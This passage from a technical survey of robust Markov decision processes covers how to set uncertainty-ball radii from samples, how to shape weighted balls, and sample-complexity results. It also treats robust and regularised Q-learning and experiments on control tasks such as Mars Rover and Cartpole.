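The sorted method is even faster over a whole sweep, because all the rows can share one sort. Zhong and Ye count about $n^2$ operations to find all the worst rows of a deterministic policy. Multiplying the nominal matrix by the values also takes about $n^2$, so with dense transitions the closed form and the sorted method need the same order of operations. The sorted method is also exact at every radius. Derman and colleagues did not include it in their experiment, so they showed that a closed form is faster than a general optimiser but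 did not compare it with the best specialised method.

The closed form has a clearer advantage when actions share a budget, because the sorted method must then also divide the budget among the actions, while the closed form only multiplies by $\|\pi_s\|_q$. The closed form also handles every $p$ in the same way.

The two methods work well together for 1-norm and infinity-norm balls. If the closed form has converged to the exact answer, one sorted sweep leaves it unchanged. Otherwise the sweep raises some values, and further sweeps raise them towards the robust value without overshooting it.

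## Choosing the radius and estimating the penalty from samples

Every penalty depends on a choice of radius. If the nominal model comes from data, a natural choice is a radius large enough that the ball contains the true model with a stated probability, such as 95 per cent. The ball is then a confidence region, like the one Wiesemann and his co-authors used, and the robust value is a lower bound on the policy's true value with at least that probability. Behzadian, Russel and colleagues (2019) base their method on this coverage condition in *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs*, and Asadi and colleagues cite such confidence regions as the main reason for studying $p$-norm balls.

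### How large a ball the data require

Suppose the data contain $N$ independent transitions from one state-action pair with $k$ possible next states, and let $\hat P$ be the observed frequencies. Weissman and four co-authors bounded the 1-norm error of $\hat P$ in 2003. In the form that Mardia, Jiao and colleagues (2018), in *Concentration Inequalities for the Empirical Distribution of Discrete Distributions*, restate, slightly simplified, the bound is

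$$\Pr\big(\|\hat P-P\|_1\ge\beta\big)\le(2^k-2)\,e^{-N\beta^2/2}.$$

The 1-norm error is twice the largest error in the probability of any subset of next states. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that a given subset's error reaches $\beta/2$ to $e^{-N\beta^2/2}$, and there are $2^k-2$ subsets to check, leaving out the empty set and the full set. Setting the right-hand side equal to a failure probability $\delta$ gives the radius

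$$\beta=\sqrt{\frac2N\,\ln\frac{2^k-2}{\delta}}.$$

This covers one row. Replacing $\delta$ with $\delta/(|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|)$ divides the failure probability equally among the rows, so by the union bound they all lie in their balls at once with probability at least $1-\delta$. The table gives the radius for a ten-by-ten grid with four actions, 1,000 samples per state-action pair and 95 per cent confidence.

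| Possible next states | One row | All 400 rows |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.113 | 0.157 |
| 100 | 0.380 | 0.396 |

The union bound adds little, because the number of rows enters only through a logarithm. The number of possible next states matters much more. With 100 next states, a radius of 0.1 would take about 15,700 samples per pair, or 6.3 million in all.

With fewer samples than states, the ball covers most of the possible distributions. For 90 samples and 100 next states, the 95 per cent radius for one row is about 1.27, and the maximum distance between two distributions is 2. Mardia and colleagues prove a tighter bound for such cases, which lowers the radius to about 1.17.

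Suppose all the estimated probabilities equal 0.5 in the two-state process with separate budgets, the uniform policy and a discount factor of 0.5. With 25 samples per pair, the radius is 0.637 and the robust return is 0.68, compared with a nominal return of 1. With 100 samples per pair, the robust return is 0.84. The radius of 0.1 used in earlier examples would require about 1,015 samples per pair and give a robust return of 0.95.

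Long horizons make the penalty much larger. With a discount factor of 0.9, a radius of 0.157 on the grid with five possible next states can lower a value by up to 0.71 times the largest gap between the values of a square's possible successors. With a discount factor of 0.99, the same radius can lower a value by up to 7.8 times that gap.

### A fixed policy needs a smaller ball

The bound is valid if the uncertainty set contains the true model, but a weaker condition is enough when the policy is chosen without looking at the data. Let $v$ be the true value of such a policy, assumed deterministic. This vector is unknown, but it does not depend on the samples. If the robust Bellman operator built from the data satisfies $T^{\pi,\mathcal U}v\le v$, then applying it repeatedly gives $v^{\pi,\mathcal U}\le v$, which is the required bound. It is therefore enough that the worst-case expected value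 of $v$ does not exceed its true expected value, and this need not hold for other vectors.

For 1-norm balls of valid rows, the earlier truncation formula turns this into a condition on the vectors $\min\{v,h\}$, where the level $h$ need only range over the entries of $v$. Hoeffding's inequality for each level and each state gives

$$\beta=\sqrt{\frac2N\,\ln\frac{|\mathcal S|^2}{\delta}} .$$

The radius no longer contains the exponential factor $2^k$. With 100 possible next states and 1,000 samples, it is 0.156 instead of 0.396. If the true rows are uniform, an estimated row is typically about 0.25 away from the true one, so the true model usually lies outside these balls. The robust value is still a valid lower bound with 95 per cent probability.

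The argument fails if the analyst used the same data to choose the policy, because the chosen policy's true value then depends on the samples. In that case, the larger radius is the safe choice.

### Shaping the ball

Behzadian and colleagues reduce the penalty by changing the shape of the ball. They show that the loss from robustness depends on how far the set extends in the direction of the value function, not on its volume. In their example, a state leads to two likely outcomes worth 0.25 each and an unlikely one worth $-1$. Shifting probability between the two likely outcomes doesn't change the return, so a good set can be wide in that direction and narrow in the direction that changes the probability of the unlikely outcome.

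Russel and colleagues use weighted norms and give the weights that minimise the penalty, subject to the squares of the weights summing to one. The weight $w(s')$ is proportional to $|v(s')-\omega|$ for the 1-norm and to its cube root for the infinity-norm. Changing the weights changes the probability that the ball contains the true row, so the method then recomputes the radius.

In the example, Behzadian and colleagues report that shaping raises the return guaranteed with 80 per cent confidence from $-0.06$ to 0.16. The second figure is slightly too high, because under their distribution for the unknown probabilities, the return exceeds 0.153 with 80 per cent probability, so no valid guarantee at that confidence can be higher than 0.153.

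The main experiments compare two ways to set the radius. The Bayesian method draws models from a posterior distribution and sets the radius to a high quantile of their distances from the mean. The frequentist method uses concentration bounds like the one above. The table shows how far the guaranteed return falls below the best nominal return, as a fraction of the best nominal return, for 1-norm balls and 95 per cent confidence.

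| Problem | Bayesian, equal weights | Bayesian, shaped | Frequentist, equal weights | Frequentist, shaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiverSwim (six states) | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| Machine replacement | 1.56 | 0.41 | 5.83 | 1.05 |
| Population growth | 5.24 | 1.84 | 5.66 | 5.55 |
| Inventory | 0.97 | 0.90 | 1.05 | 0.99 |
| Cart-pole | 0.77 | 0.12 | 0.78 | 0.77 |

When the nominal return is positive, a loss of 1 means the guaranteed return is zero. Shaping greatly reduces the loss in most of the Bayesian cases, but even with shaping, the frequentist guarantee for the inventory problem is only 1 per cent of the nominal return. These losses also reflect the choice of a new policy for each uncertainty set. The frequentist bounds require weights that do not depend on the data used to set the radius, so an analyst should use one part of the data to choose the weights and another to set the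 radius.

The Bayesian method also has a practical limit, because it needs many posterior samples. With 400 state-action pairs, the union bound requires the 99.9875th percentile of the distances. If there are fewer than 8,000 samples, the procedure cannot estimate that percentile and just returns the largest distance in the sample.

### How many samples robust learning needs

A ball can also represent a difference between the system that produced the data and the one where the policy will run. Its radius then stays the same however many samples are collected. If the two systems are within $\sigma$ of each other and the estimate is within $\beta$ of the system that produced the data, a radius of $\sigma+\beta$ covers both errors, by the triangle inequality.

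Research on sample complexity keeps $\sigma$ fixed and asks how many samples suffice to find a policy whose robust value is within $\varepsilon$ of the best. It usually assumes a simulator that returns independent next states for any state-action pair, and rewards between 0 and 1. In 2023, Clavier and colleagues proved a bound proportional to $|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|/((1-\gamma)^4\varepsilon^2)$ for $p$-norm balls, with a better rate for small radii. A 2024 paper by Clavier and colleagues improves this for sa-rectangular balls to

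$$\frac{|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|}{(1-\gamma)^2\,\max\{1-\gamma,\,\sigma\}\,\varepsilon^2},$$

leaving out constants and logarithms, and proves a matching lower bound for almost the full range of radii. Up to $\sigma=1-\gamma$, robust learning costs as much as ordinary learning. Beyond that it costs less. With a discount factor of 0.99 and $\sigma=0.1$, the formula gives a tenth of the ordinary number.

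Fewer samples are needed partly because the adversary makes the states' values more similar. Under a 1-norm ball of radius $\sigma$, the adversary can always send the process to the worst state with probability at least $\sigma/2$. Comparing the Bellman equations at the best and worst states shows that the robust values therefore differ by at most $1/(1-\gamma+\gamma\sigma/2)$. In the example this bound is about 17, compared with 100 without uncertainty. The argument no longer works if impossible transitions must stay impossible.

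For s-rectangular balls, the upper bound replaces $\sigma$ with the shared radius times the policy's smallest dual norm $\|\pi_s\|_*$ over the states. After rescaling the radii to make the comparison fair, Clavier and colleagues conclude that a shared radius requires no more samples than separate radii. Their lower bound for a shared radius covers only the infinity-norm.

Wang, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets*, still list the 2024 result as the optimal rate for $p$-norm balls. Their own bounds apply to sets that limit the KL divergence from the nominal row, and also depend on the smallest positive transition probability, $p_{\min}$. Once the permitted divergence reaches $\ln(1/p_{\min})$, the adversary can make any possible transition certain. The learner then only has to find out which transitions are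 possible, which takes about $|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|/p_{\min}$ samples for any $\varepsilon$. For long-run average rewards, *Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2026) gives optimal rates for separate 1-norm budgets and leaves coupled budgets open.

### Learning without estimating the model

The closed forms also work without a table of estimated probabilities. Q-learning is a standard method that stores an estimate $q(s,a)$ of the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards, and corrects it after each observed transition. Derman and colleagues subtract the two penalties from the target. After a transition from $s$ to $s'$ with reward $r$, the update with step size $\eta$ is

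$$q(s,a)\leftarrow q(s,a)+\eta\Big[r+\gamma\max_b q(s',b)-\alpha_{sa}-\gamma\beta_{sa}\|v\|_2-q(s,a)\Big],\qquad v(s)=\max_b q(s,b).$$

One observed transition is enough because the penalty does not depend on the nominal probabilities. The exact worst case over valid rows does depend on them, so one transition is not enough to estimate it this way. Suppose two next states worth 0 and 1 are equally likely and the adversary may move 0.2 of probability, so the worst expected value is 0.3. Treating each observed next state as the whole nominal row gives 0 half the time and 0.8 the other half, which averages 0.4.

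The convergence theorem guarantees that $q$ tends to the optimal robust values with probability one if, for every state-action pair, the step sizes lie between 0 and 1 and have an infinite sum but a finite sum of squares. The learner must therefore try every pair infinitely often. The radii are inputs to the method, so they describe a change in the system and do not account for errors from stopping early.

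The theorem covers only sa-rectangular sets. The update takes the maximum over single actions, so it cannot represent the randomised policies that may be best when actions share a budget.

For a fixed policy, the same idea gives a robust version of temporal-difference learning, which updates state values from transitions generated by the policy. *Robust Reinforcement Learning in Finance* (2025) uses the update

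$$v(s)\leftarrow v(s)+\eta\big[r+\gamma v(s')-v(s)+\gamma\langle u^*,v\rangle\big],$$

where $u^*$ is the worst error for the current values. For a plain zero-sum ball, the last term is $-\gamma\beta\,\kappa_q(v)$. The paper obtains an error of order $1/\sqrt K$ after $K$ updates by applying the theory of ordinary temporal-difference learning to the worst transition probabilities. That argument is incomplete, because those probabilities change with $v$.

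### The Mars Rover test

Derman and colleagues tested their q-learning update on a ten-by-ten grid where a rover looks for the shortest path to a goal. Shorter paths carry a greater risk of hitting a rock, which ends the episode with a negative reward. The rover moves at random with a fixed probability, which was zero during training, and otherwise moves in the chosen direction. Both radii were 0.01.

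| Method | Time per update | Time to converge |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary q-learning | 1.24 microseconds | under 4 seconds |
| Twice-regularised q-learning | 7.7 microseconds | under 4 seconds |
| Robust q-learning with an optimiser | 30,000 microseconds | over 2 minutes |

All three learned the task within 100 iterations. When the experimenters raised the probability of random moves, the twice-regularised policy performed about as well as the optimiser's policy, and both lost less reward than the ordinary policy. As in the planning experiments, the slow baseline is a general-purpose optimiser. The theory for the unrestricted ball also doesn't cover this test, because the monotonicity bound permits no transition uncertainty on such a grid.

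### Estimating the norm from a batch

The update needs the norm of $v$ over all states. In a large or continuous state space, nobody can compute that. Derman and colleagues instead draw a batch $B$ of past states from memory, use

$$\|v\|_B^2=\sum_{s\in B}v(s)^2,$$

and smooth the result with a moving average.

This sum does not estimate the norm. If the batch is a uniform sample, the sum's expected value is $|B|/|\mathcal S|$ times the full sum of squares. With 10,000 states worth 10 each, the true norm is 1,000, but a batch of 100 gives 100 and a batch of 400 gives 200. Changing the batch size therefore has the same effect as changing the radius. Multiplying the sum by $|\mathcal S|/|B|$ would correct the scale, but in a continuous space the corrected norm is generally infinite. In the Mars Rover comparison, the experimenters weighted each state by its share of the batch, which gives a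 mean square instead of a sum. In the example above, its square root is 10 for both batch sizes.

The states in memory are also only those the learner has visited, which may not include the states that matter to an adversary. Centring the values does not solve this. With a zero-sum 1-norm ball, the values enter the penalty only as half their range, which is finite even in a continuous space if the values are bounded. But the range within a batch cannot exceed the true range, so the estimated penalty is too small unless the batch contains both extremes.

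### Cartpole, Acrobot and MountainCar

In 2023, Derman and colleagues combined the batch norm with a double deep Q-network, which replaces the table of $q$ values with a neural network. They trained ordinary, robust and twice-regularised versions on three small simulated control tasks: balancing a pole on a cart (Cartpole), swinging up a two-link arm (Acrobot) and driving an underpowered car up a hill (MountainCar). The robust and twice-regularised versions both used radii of 0.0001. An update on Cartpole took 0.25 milliseconds for the ordinary version, 0.83 for the twice-regularised version and 7.7 for the robust version, which uses an optimiser.

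After training, the agents were tested with changes to two physical parameters in each task. The twice-regularised and robust agents performed similarly, and both usually kept more of their reward than the ordinary agent. When the mass of the pole changed in Cartpole, all three did about equally well. In MountainCar, the twice-regularised agent coped much better with changes in gravity than the other two. When the dynamics changed abruptly at step 20, the twice-regularised and robust agents both did better than the ordinary one, especially for large changes.

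These gains probably come from the way the penalty affects training, since the penalty itself does not explain them. With the same radii everywhere, the update subtracts the same amount from the target for every state and action. In a process that never ends, this lowers all values equally and leaves the best policy unchanged. In the three control tasks, every step before the end earns the same reward, so a constant deduction of less than 1 per step also leaves the best policy unchanged. On the Mars Rover grid, the deduction lowers the reward for each step, which if anything favours the shorter and riskier paths. Some of the gains may be chance, as the control tasks had five training runs per method.

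If the radii are set from data, a state-action pair with few samples gets a larger radius than one with many, so the penalty steers the policy away from poorly known actions. A penalty that uses only the possible next states also varies between state-action pairs.

### A method for continuous state spaces

Value functions on continuous spaces must usually be approximated, for example by a weighted sum of features. *Robust Markov Decision Processes on Continuous State Spaces* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) explains why the usual ways of fitting an approximation can fail for robust values. Minimising the robust Bellman error is a non-convex problem. Repeated updates can diverge because the robust operator is a contraction in the largest error across states, while the projection onto the features minimises an average squared error. Earlier convergence guarantees needed a small discount factor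 $\gamma$ or an uncertainty set whose size shrinks in proportion to $1-\gamma$.

Their method avoids these conditions by giving up the norm ball. It assumes an s-rectangular set in which the transition probabilities at each state are a mixture of $K$ given models:

$$P(\cdot\mid s,a)=\sum_{k=1}^K w_k(s)\,P_k(\cdot\mid s,a).$$

The adversary chooses the weights at each state and applies the same weights to all actions. The learner must be able to sample from each of the $K$ models but need not know their probabilities. If the set allows all mixtures, the bound on the value at each state is the lowest of $K$ ordinary Bellman updates, with no dual norm.

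Li and colleagues prove that their method evaluates a fixed policy to accuracy $\varepsilon$ with a number of samples proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$, up to logarithmic factors. The guarantee holds with high probability and for any discount factor below 1. With linear features, the error caused by the features adds to $\varepsilon$.

One of their examples is a supply chain where the $K$ models are simulators with low, normal and peak demand. The computed value is the worst case over mixtures of these three models at each state. A demand rate between two of them generally produces a distribution outside these mixtures, so the policy's value at that rate could be lower than the computed value.
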